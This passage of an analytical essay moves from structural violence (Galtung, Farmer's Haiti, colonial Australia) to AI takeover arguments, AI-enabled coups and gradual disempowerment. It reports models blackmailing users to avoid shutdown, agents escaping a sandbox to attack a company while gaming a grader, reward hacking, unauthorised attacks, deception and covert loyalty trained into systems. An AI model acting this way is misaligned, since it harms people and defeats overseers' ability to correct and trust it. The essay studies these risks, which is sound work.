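Galtung called violence "personal" when someone commits it and "structural" when no one does. He thought violence was present in a country where the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes, even if nobody had attacked anyone. His example of a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance fits the structural category awkwardly, because each husband acts on a particular woman and may well know it. A better example is a feudal hierarchy, which he thought was violent "regardless of who staffs it". That phrase suggests a rough test,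 which is whether the harm would continue if everyone in the arrangement were replaced.

Galtung treated intention as a separate matter from whether violence is structural. If lawmakers design a school system to keep one group poor, they intend the result even though nobody attacks the group's children. Structural violence can therefore have an intending agent, although it often has none. Galtung complained that moral codes directed against intended harm catch "the small fry" and miss the much larger harms that nobody intends.

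### Counting the deaths

Galtung's definition is too broad to measure as a whole, but researchers can estimate how many deaths are avoidable. The simplest way starts by dividing a population by its life expectancy, which gives the number of deaths a year if the population stays the same size. A country of 50 million people with a life expectancy of 50 has about 1,000,000 deaths a year. If its people could live to 75 on average, it would have about 667,000. The difference of about 333,000 deaths a year, a third of the total, is the estimate of avoidable deaths.

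Everyone dies eventually, so this figure compares yearly deaths in two populations of the same size, one of which has fewer deaths and births because people live longer. Counting lost years gives the same figure. Each year a million people die, on average 25 years too early, losing 25 million years of life in total, or 333,000 full lives of 75 years.

The best-known estimate for the world is by Köhler and Alcock (1976), in *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*. They asked how many extra deaths occur each year because wealth is unequally distributed between countries. An article from the Context Institute explains their method and repeats it with data for 1979:

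1. Plot each country's life expectancy against its income per person. Among poor countries, life expectancy rises steeply with income, but among rich ones it hardly rises at all.
2. Find the life expectancy that goes with the world's average income. In 1979 it was 70 years. Equal incomes would therefore help poor countries a great deal and cost rich ones only a few years of life.
3. For each country, estimate the yearly deaths at its actual life expectancy and at 70, and subtract.
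4. Add up the differences.

India had 677 million people in 1979 and a life expectancy of 52, which gives about 13 million deaths a year. At a life expectancy of 70 there would have been 9.7 million, so India accounted for 3.3 million of the total.

Høivik (1977), in *The Demography of Structural Violence*, used a different standard. He compared the world's actual life expectancy with one he considered attainable, and got a higher figure.

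| Estimate | Year of data | Standard of comparison | Avoidable deaths a year | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and Alcock | 1965 | Equal income in every country | 14 million | 23% |
| Høivik | 1970 | Life expectancy of 72 instead of 53 | 18 million | 26% |
| Context Institute | 1979 | Equal income in every country | 11 million | 15% |

The Context Institute estimates that even the lowest of these is about sixty times the average annual number of battle deaths between 1965 and the early 1980s.

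The figures are rough, partly because dividing population by life expectancy gives the exact number of deaths only when a population neither grows nor shrinks. A growing country such as India has many young people and usually fewer deaths than the formula gives, and Høivik worked out corrections for this. The equal-income standard also leaves out inequality within countries, which was a large part of what Galtung had in mind.

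The more serious problem is that a correlation between income and life expectancy doesn't show that redistributing income would have saved these people. In *Structural Violence at the World Level* (1979), Alcock and Köhler recalled their "economic law of life", by which each 7.7% rise in a poor country's income goes with one more year of life on average. But China accounted for three-quarters of the fall in deaths between 1965 and 1979, because its life expectancy rose from 50 to 64, although it was still poor in 1979. This is good evidence that many of the earlier deaths were avoidable, as Galtung's definition requires, but it is also evidence that the distribution of income between countries was not their only cause.

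### A dam in Haiti

Paul Farmer, an American doctor and anthropologist, used Galtung's term to explain why his patients in rural Haiti fell ill. In *On Suffering and Structural Violence*, Farmer (1996) tells the story of Acéphie Joseph, whose parents had farmed a fertile valley until Haiti's largest dam flooded it in 1956. They moved to stony ground above the reservoir and became very poor. As a young woman, Acéphie carried produce to market past an army barracks. Soldiers were the only men in the region with salaries, and she began a relationship with a married captain. "It was a way out," she told Farmer. The captain died within months. She later found work as a maid in the capital, became ill after the birth of her daughter, and died of AIDS in 1991.

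Nobody in this story wanted Acéphie to die, but Farmer insists that her death was a consequence of human agency. Officials in Port-au-Prince conceived the dam, planners in Washington drafted it, and the people who lost their land got neither electricity nor water from it. He therefore uses "structural violence" for harm that results from decisions made by people far away who were aiming at something else.

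Farmer also applies the term "structural violence" to Chouchou Louis, a young man whom soldiers tortured to death in 1992 after they took his remark about the state of the roads as criticism of a military coup. By Galtung's definition this was personal violence. Farmer treats the two deaths together because poverty and powerlessness had put both victims at risk long before they met any soldier. That is a fair point about risk, but it blurs a distinction that is important here, since Chouchou's killers meant to hurt him.

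One life story can't show that the dam caused Acéphie's illness, although her father believed it had. Better evidence comes from places where doctors changed the arrangements and tracked the results. *Structural Violence and Clinical Medicine* (Farmer, Nizeye and colleagues, 2006) describes a clinic in Baltimore where, in the early 1990s, black patients with HIV were less likely to have received the standard drugs than white patients at the same stage of the disease. The clinicians reduced the cost of care, treated addiction and mental illness alongside HIV, and improved care in the community. Within a few years, the differences in outcome between racial and income groups had largely disappeared among the patients studied. The virus was the same, so the earlier differences must have come mostly from the way people got treatment.

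Farmer and colleagues also report a case in which a humane policy did harm. Health authorities had long promoted breast-feeding for all infants in poor countries, because unclean water made bottle-feeding dangerous. Once HIV had spread, the same advice led mothers to pass the virus to their children. Transmission rates were as high as 25 to 40 per cent. In Haiti, Farmer's organisation brought them down to about 2 per cent with drugs, infant formula and clean water. When it took this approach to Rwanda, local and global policymakers, who were trying to save infants, resisted, arguing that formula was not feasible there. Like the discharge limit in the example of the twenty factories, the breast-feeding rule had been sensible when health authorities adopted it, but conditions had changed.

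### Harm too slow to notice

The literary scholar Rob Nixon named a related idea "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). This is harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, spread over so much time and space that people don't see it as an event. You On AI Field Guide's *Slow Violence* lists contaminated groundwater, declining fisheries and eroding soil as examples, and notes that such harm can be denied at every moment.

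Galtung described structural violence as essentially static. Slow violence gets worse with time, so it is the closer model for a gradual loss of human control. But slow harm can also be intentional, as when a company knowingly poisons a river over thirty years.

### How intention developed in colonial Australia

The British government that sent the first fleet of convicts to Australia in 1787 had no plan to destroy its inhabitants. Moses (2000), in *An antipodean genocide?*, quotes the first governor's orders to win their affections and punish anyone who killed them wantonly. Yet around Port Phillip, now Melbourne, the Aboriginal population later fell from about 10,000 to 1,907 in eighteen years. Disease reportedly killed about 5,000 and white violence about 1,000.

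The historian Tony Barta explained such collapses with what he called "relations of genocide". He was adapting Marx, who held that the relation between workers and owners does not depend on how they feel about each other. In Barta's account, settlers doomed Aboriginal people by taking the land those people lived on, whatever any settler intended. Barta accepted that, on this analysis, perhaps nobody was directly responsible for the deaths.

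Patrick Wolfe, another historian of Australia, argued that "invasion is a structure not an event" because settlers come to stay. *A Structure, Not an Event* explains that he used the term "structural genocide" to connect mass killing with removal from the land and forced assimilation, since each eliminates native people as a distinct people. Both men implied that the structure still operates, a view that *Political economy of genocide in Australia* calls a distinct minority opinion among genocide scholars.

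Moses objects that Barta avoids the problem of intention. The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide by the "intent to destroy" a group. Moses compares genocide to murder and argues that killing without that intent is closer to manslaughter. But he still thinks the structure was important, because it explains how the intention arose.

In 1822 Britain cut the duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool. Sheep farming spread quickly over Aboriginal hunting grounds. Aboriginal people fought back by killing sheep and shepherds. Some farmers faced ruin, and settlers began to call openly for extermination. The outcome depended largely on who controlled the government.

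In Tasmania, Governor George Arthur wanted a peaceful settlement and resisted these calls. Under pressure, he ordered Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, then declared martial law, and finally had the survivors moved to small islands, where most of them soon died. Moses classes this as expulsion rather than genocide, and thinks the colony's strong links with London restrained the settlers.

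Queensland governed itself from 1859 and had no such restraint. Sheep and cattle farmers dominated the parliamentary committee meant to investigate the killings. The colony's Native Police, made up of Aboriginal men from other districts under white officers, had orders to "disperse" any large gathering, which an officer told the committee meant firing at the people in it. The policy lasted until 1896, and Moses judges that it met the UN definition of genocide.

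If he is right, the structural and intentional explanations apply to different stages of the same history. Demand for wool brought settlers into conflict with the people whose land they wanted, and the conflict gave the settlers, and then a government, a reason to want those people dead. Queensland is a better example than the Holocaust of a catastrophe that started without an intending agent and later acquired one. On Browning's account, the intention to kill the Jews also formed late, but the Nazis had wanted them gone from the beginning.

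Even in the early years, though, the colonists took the land on purpose, and by "civilising" Aboriginal people they meant ending the Aboriginal way of life. From the 1820s many colonists expected Aboriginal people to die out, so they foresaw many of the deaths. Moses calls the outcome inevitable once Britain had decided on a pastoral economy, but he also mentions that Britain signed treaties recognising native land rights in North America and New Zealand. It could have tried the same in Australia, although treaties would not have stopped the diseases.

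### Objections to calling it violence

Critics complained that Galtung's term "structural violence" seemed to cover everything he disliked. The economist Kenneth Boulding, a friendlier critic, credited Galtung with drawing attention to poverty but thought the metaphor misleading, according to Hillesund and Østby's *Inequality, Culture, and Violence* (2026). Poverty is not much like a thug beating someone up, and the processes that keep people poor differ from those that lead to fighting. Someone who uses one word for both may look for the wrong remedy. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady similarly argued in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008) that such a wide definition encourages people to think they face a single problem with a single solution.

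Galtung had partly anticipated this. He distinguished personal from structural violence, held that either could exist without the other, and sometimes called the structural kind "social injustice" to avoid overusing the word "violence". Mark Vorobej's *Structural Violence*, a reply to Coady, argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each of Coady's criticisms and that the concept of structural violence is still useful to peace researchers.

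The dispute over the word matters less than it may seem, because a reader who prefers "avoidable death" can still accept every figure in the table above. Later researchers have also largely preferred more specific terms. Hillesund and Østby find that studies of conflict measure particular inequalities, such as those between ethnic groups. They know of no attempt by conflict researchers to quantify structural violence as such; Köhler and Alcock counted only the deaths it causes.

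A harder objection to answer is that talk of structures hides the people who benefit and make the decisions. Galtung invited this objection when he called guilt "a less interesting" question than whether violence is direct or indirect. Moses makes much the same objection to Barta, and it is clearly justified in the case of Queensland, where the farmers who profited from the killings also helped to direct them.

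In Galtung's defence, he thought the most important inequality was the unequal power to decide who gets what, so an analysis that follows him should identify the people who hold that power, as Farmer's work does. But identifying them is not enough, because a landlord who profits from an unjust system may be unable to change it alone. The philosopher Iris Marion Young later built an account of responsibility around people in that position.

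### Slow violence and AI

Sue Anne Teo, a legal scholar, has applied Nixon's idea to AI. Most writing on AI and human rights asks how the technology affects particular rights, such as privacy. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, argues that AI also wears away the framework those rights depend on, and that it does so at three levels:

- **The individual.** Human rights are supposed to let a person hold the powerful to account. People who can't understand how an AI system harmed them have difficulty doing so.
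- **Particular rights.** Privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought each rest on assumptions about how people live and communicate, and AI is undermining them.
- **Human dignity.** Even broad readings of dignity, the usual foundation for all of these rights, don't deal with some of the new problems.

This stretches "violence" further than Galtung did, because the immediate victim is a legal and moral framework rather than anyone's body or mind. Teo's argument is also conceptual and doesn't measure how far the erosion has gone. Her point about individuals still matters for control, because if a slow harm also takes away people's ability to notice it and complain, nobody may correct it in time. In Baltimore, by contrast, researchers could see which patients were missing out, and clinicians could change the service.

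### Could such harm become total or permanent?

Research on structural violence gives good reason to think that mass harm can occur without anyone intending it. Millions of people have died preventable deaths, and often nobody intended them. The research gives much less reason to think that such harm can affect everyone or last for ever, as it would have to in an existential catastrophe.

Galtung thought that unjust structures tend to entrench themselves. He expected social systems to drift towards arrangements in which the same people rank low in income, education and power at once, unless someone deliberately and persistently prevents it. People in that position have little money, knowledge or influence with which to organise. But this was a hypothesis about inequality, and entrenched structures can still change. Estimated avoidable deaths fell by about a fifth between 1965 and 1979, even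 as the world's population grew, and the clinics in Baltimore and Haiti achieved large changes within years.

The harm was also never total, since Aboriginal Australians survived. *A Structure, Not an Event* criticises scholars who cite Wolfe without engaging with Indigenous people, because this can write them out of history again. In Queensland the killing eased where Aboriginal people submitted, and farmers came to rely on their labour. People who depend on the work of those they exploit have a selfish reason to keep them alive.

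Every structure in this literature left some people in charge. Officials could have moved the dam, London could have restrained Queensland, and policymakers could change their advice on breast-feeding. Gradual disempowerment would have to take control away from officials and policymakers like these too, and neither Galtung's theory nor the colonial cases include an arrangement that has done that.

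## How would a deliberate AI takeover or AI-assisted coup happen?

An AI system seeking control for itself, or a small group of people using AI to seek it, could push aside even the people who stay in charge under unjust social arrangements.

### The argument in six premises

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the case for an AI takeover into six premises so that readers could dispute them one at a time. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

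Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and Carlsmith gave each a rough probability.

| Premise | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
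| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%, Carlsmith's estimate for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He called the figure highly unstable, and a year later he had raised it to more than 10%. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain but keeps his other numbers gets almost 10%.

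Carlsmith's fifth premise counts power-seeking "in aggregate", so his argument also covers a world in which thousands of AI systems each take a little power. Each system would intend its own gain, but perhaps none would intend humanity's loss of control, in which case the catastrophe would have no intending agent. An AI takeover in the usual sense requires one system, or several acting together, to aim at control over people.

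### Why power helps with almost any aim

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers. Staying switched on would help too, since it can't prove theorems after people shut it down. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals, though there are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

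Such a system would intend humanity's loss of control only as a means, as a burglar breaks a window to get into a house. Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but is passive. A system that seeks power works against the people trying to stop it.

An agent with almost any aim would probably want to keep its options open, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If its preferences among the four are random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on.

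In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used instrumental convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. J. Dmitri Gallow tested that argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and prefer choices that leave more choices open later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, two other goals on Bostrom's list. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) reports that Gallow concluded the instrumental convergence thesis has "grains of truth" but gives far too little support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

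Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results depend on the assumption that an AI system's desires are random. Developers don't choose a system's aims at random. If they train it to finish long projects on a budget, it will probably acquire aims for which resources are useful, whatever is true of aims in general. This is a good reply, but it means that Bostrom's side can no longer argue from aims in general. Anyone who thinks takeover is the default now has to say which aims training produces.

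Power must also be worth the risk of trying to get it. Suppose a system would get 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything if it took over, and nothing if it tried and failed. If it maximises its expected gain, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if cooperating would get it only 1% of what it wants, a 2% chance of success would be enough. Modest aims, which cooperation can mostly satisfy, are therefore much safer than ambitious ones, even if power would help with both.

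### Would anyone build such systems, and would they go wrong?

The simplest objection to the first premise is that progress will stall. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls this a "technical plateau" and gives two reasons to doubt it: so much talent and money is going into AI, and systems of roughly human ability could already be dangerous. An incident in July 2026 has strengthened this case. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. Hacking is one way to gain power, and these agents were good enough at it to do real harm.

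Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI since the 1980s, objects to the second premise. He argues that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that perform services and have no goals of their own. Carlsmith thinks pursuing goals is very useful for complicated work in the real world. Developers may therefore build goal pursuit into their systems on purpose, or training on such work may produce it even if they don't. Companies are already selling agents, though Drexler may be right that safer designs are possible.

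As some point out, companies have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would be bad for business. But a company racing its competitors may cut corners, and even a careful company can only fix the faults it finds before release.

The third premise is about how developers give a system its aims. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes in ways that raise the score. Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong:

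- **The score rewards the wrong thing.** Developers wanted one system to win a boat race but rewarded it for points in the game. It learned to steer in circles and collect points.
- **The score is right, but the system learns the wrong goal from it.** One system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, so it collected those too, and it went on collecting them in places without monsters.

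Neither fault matters much in a game, but in a system capable of taking over, a mistaken goal might stay hidden until the system encountered a situation unlike those in its training.

The best objection to this premise is the behaviour of language models. Bostrom and others, writing before these models existed, imagined minds with alien goals. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and AI Frontiers observes that they seem to have vaguely human aims and show no sign of maximising anything. But the same essay notes that developers now train these models further, by reinforcement, to get correct answers to hard problems, which may make them behave less like humans. Even human aims are not especially safe, because people also fight over scarce resources.

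The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon offer a different reason for hope, arguing that an agent intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and abandon any that were foolish or monstrous. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without abandoning their goals.

### Could power-seeking grow into a takeover?

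Even if some systems seek power, people will resist them. A clumsy attempt to take power would alert people, and developers could shut the system down and retrain it. The fifth premise is therefore true only if some systems can overcome this resistance.

Bales and colleagues suggest three routes to an AI takeover. A system might be far more capable than any person. Software is easy to copy, so a vast number of AI systems might exist, and together they could be powerful even if each was no cleverer than a human. Or people might hand over power willingly, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

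The second route works only if the copies cooperate, and there is some evidence that bad behaviour can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any work by teammates. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But copying a shortcut is very different from joining a secret campaign for power, which might take months and would offer many chances to defect.

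Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity could survive, and find four ways. Science may hit a barrier to more powerful AI, people may ban the most powerful systems, the systems may have harmless goals, or people may reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. Any one of these would be enough. If each has an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail, the risk of destruction is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Raising each chance to nine in ten lowers the risk to one in ten thousand.

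Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's framing is useful because optimists have to say what they are relying on. But the result depends heavily on whether the four safeguards fail together. For example, a race between countries might weaken two of them by preventing a ban and leaving less time to find harmful goals. The figures also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are considering a period of several thousand years, while he stops at 2070.

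The sixth premise is true almost by definition if permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith objects to systems that have escaped human control and impose their rule. He does not assume that people should always keep power, and some readers may think that AI rulers could govern well.

### The claim that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

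1. Engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands the result in detail.
2. Training for success produces something like wants, because systems that keep pursuing a target succeed more often.
3. Those wants will not match what the developers had in mind. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
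4. Whatever a superintelligence wants, living people are unlikely to be the best way to get it. They use resources, and they might build a rival superintelligence.
5. It would win. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner.
6. Humanity would have no second attempt.

Critics have good grounds for disputing the third step, because developers can test a system halfway through training and change it, while evolution involved no such checks. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that developers could have more control than evolution or the chimpanzees had and still not have enough.

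The fourth step also needs more than a slight mismatch. A superintelligence that cared about people even a little might leave them a small part of what it controlled, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even this much care is unlikely to come out of training, which would more likely produce an interest in something that only resembles human welfare. That is possible, but it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain of it.

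The final step is doubtful because developers will probably build many weaker systems first and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to take over can't show what a stronger one will do once it has the chance. This problem is real, but its size depends on how suddenly AI improves. Their book makes a plausible case that a takeover could kill everyone, but their near-certainty that it would happen requires every doubtful step to turn out as they expect.

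### How people could use AI to seize power

People could also be the intending agents. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and his government collapsed within days. Anyone who wanted to rule a country has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Even in Nazi Germany, Heydrich needed the ministries' help.

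Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. If machines can fight, keep records, watch the population and write the laws, a leader can do without soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader even against the law.
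- **Secret loyalty.** People inside an AI company could train a system to serve them covertly. If it then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and governments and armies might buy the result without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have much better AI than everyone else, and use it to plan strategy or develop weapons.

An AI-assisted coup doesn't require a misaligned AI. A system that does what its developers want reduces the danger in Carlsmith's third premise, but it makes a coup easier if the developers want power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as a separate problem from AI takeover, and rejects the idea that everything depends on alignment.

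It also warns that if AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years, courts and parliaments would still work at a human pace. The same speed-up would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Plotters with AI advisers might act before anyone could organise against them.

One objection is that AI would first have to replace the people who run the army and the ministries. Until then, the plotters need human helpers, any of whom may talk. But an army may automate for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of a rival's drones, in which case the plotters would only have to wait. Another objection is that rival companies or other countries may have AI of similar quality.

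Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar build their argument on a real weakness of past coups, which is that they needed other people's obedience. The argument requires no new motive, since people have long wanted absolute power. It does depend on a forecast that machines will become good enough to replace nearly all the people whose obedience matters.

A successful coup would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Some people would still be in charge, and most dictatorships end because the dictator dies or his supporters desert him. But AI systems could stay loyal to an office or a family for centuries. If the regime also had no serious foreign rival, most of humanity might never regain a say in its future.

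### What do present AI systems aim at?

People's motives for plotting a coup are familiar, but an AI takeover requires a system with aims that would lead it to seize control. The clearest recent evidence concerns a more limited aim, getting a high score.

During training, a program called a grader scores an AI system's work. A system may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two usually look the same, because a good grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about the grader:

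1. They used a language model to write thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, the grader rewarded one thing, while users or OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on a set in which the preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy did what its own documents said the grader liked, the model was seeking reward.

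Many of the tests used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders, respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

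This is strong evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behavior, and that training can increase the effect. It is weaker evidence about the products people use, because the o3 versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly programming.

Released models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a cheating test of 20 models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and reported nothing.

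| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same score as Fable 5.2. Even so, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so building a capable agent does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a model with a low score may have learned to do honest work, or it may have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, sometimes sided with the user over the grader because it thought the choice they gave it was a test.

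Some cheating is much more serious than a bad shortcut. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on simulated cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the model's protective filters off. GPT-6 Astra was instructed only to complete the test, but it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

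### Seeking reward and wanting power

An AI system that cheats has shown that it will break a rule to get a result, but most cheating doesn't require a lasting ambition, such as gaining power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score on a test, and had no apparent use for the company once the test was over.

Seeking a grader's approval can still lead a system to seek power. Højmark and colleagues distinguish systems that value approval for its own sake from systems that use it for another end, such as avoiding changes to their goals or gaining influence later. Both kinds please the grader while it is watching, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The second kind has no reason to behave once graders no longer have power over it. The first kind might also want power if it planned far enough ahead, because controlling the grader would let it guarantee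 itself a perfect score.

Cheating may also lead to other bad behaviour. Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks (The Decoder, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*). The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. This is better evidence of a link between cheating and wider misalignment than any count of how often models cheat, although the researchers had made the cheating easy to learn.

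Attempts by a system to keep itself running are closer to a desire for power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the year before in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. In the paper's newer cases, models sabotaged code and helped with fraud. Instrumental convergence predicts the blackmail, but it happened in invented scenarios, and the models, trained on human writing, may have been playing a part they knew from fiction.

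Outside such scenarios, there are many recorded cases of AI misconduct but few that resemble a bid for control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the testing organisation METR, collects cases of agents exceeding their authority. In 25 of them the agent also deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. Some agents came close to having what they would need to set up a small unauthorised copy of an AI system, but METR judged that they were far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

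*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) is the broadest assessment and is more cautious still. It reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a power-seeking system might have, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold in ordinary use.

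Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They gave six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, the same rating. Studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in ordinary use. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps no study responsibly could, because that might mean letting a system try to escape.

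The review covers only models available by mid-2025, and one finding already looks out of date. Uuk and colleagues thought it "weakly implausible" that models understood their own situation, but GPT-5.5 has since recognised experiments as tests and changed its behaviour accordingly. The review also leaves out cases in which people hand decisions to AI and no system resists them.

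## How could people lose control gradually without anyone taking it?

A takeover or coup requires a person or AI system that seeks control. But people could also give control away, one decision at a time, without anyone seeking it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He thought the familiar picture of catastrophe, in which AI suddenly overpowers its makers, was unlikely and a slower failure was more realistic.

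### Getting what can be measured

Some goals are easier to measure over a short time than others. A campaign can test a hundred ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the one that works, but it can't use trial and error to help him work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources. Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning would widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can try out a vast number of strategies.

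Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80% of them, so the police record 800. The police can lower that figure to 600 either by preventing 250 burglaries or by making the report form so tedious that only 60% of victims finish it. If the city rewards an AI system for lowering recorded burglaries, the system has no reason to prefer prevention, and the tedious form is cheaper.

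People would notice a trick as simple as this and choose a better measure. But Christiano expects the tricks to eventually become too complicated for people to follow. People would then need AI to correct them, and the AI doing the correcting would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Investors might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because for a while people really would be getting richer.

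Nobody in this story intends for humanity to lose control. Companies pursue profit, and police forces pursue lower crime figures. The second half of the essay, which ends "with a bang", concerns AI systems that do seek influence. Christiano offers a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what its users want.

### Why economies and governments serve people at all

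Institutions have always pursued imperfect measures, and yet many of them have served people fairly well. A group of six researchers has proposed an explanation for this, and a reason to think it may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper, and in a longer version called *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems roughly serve human interests.
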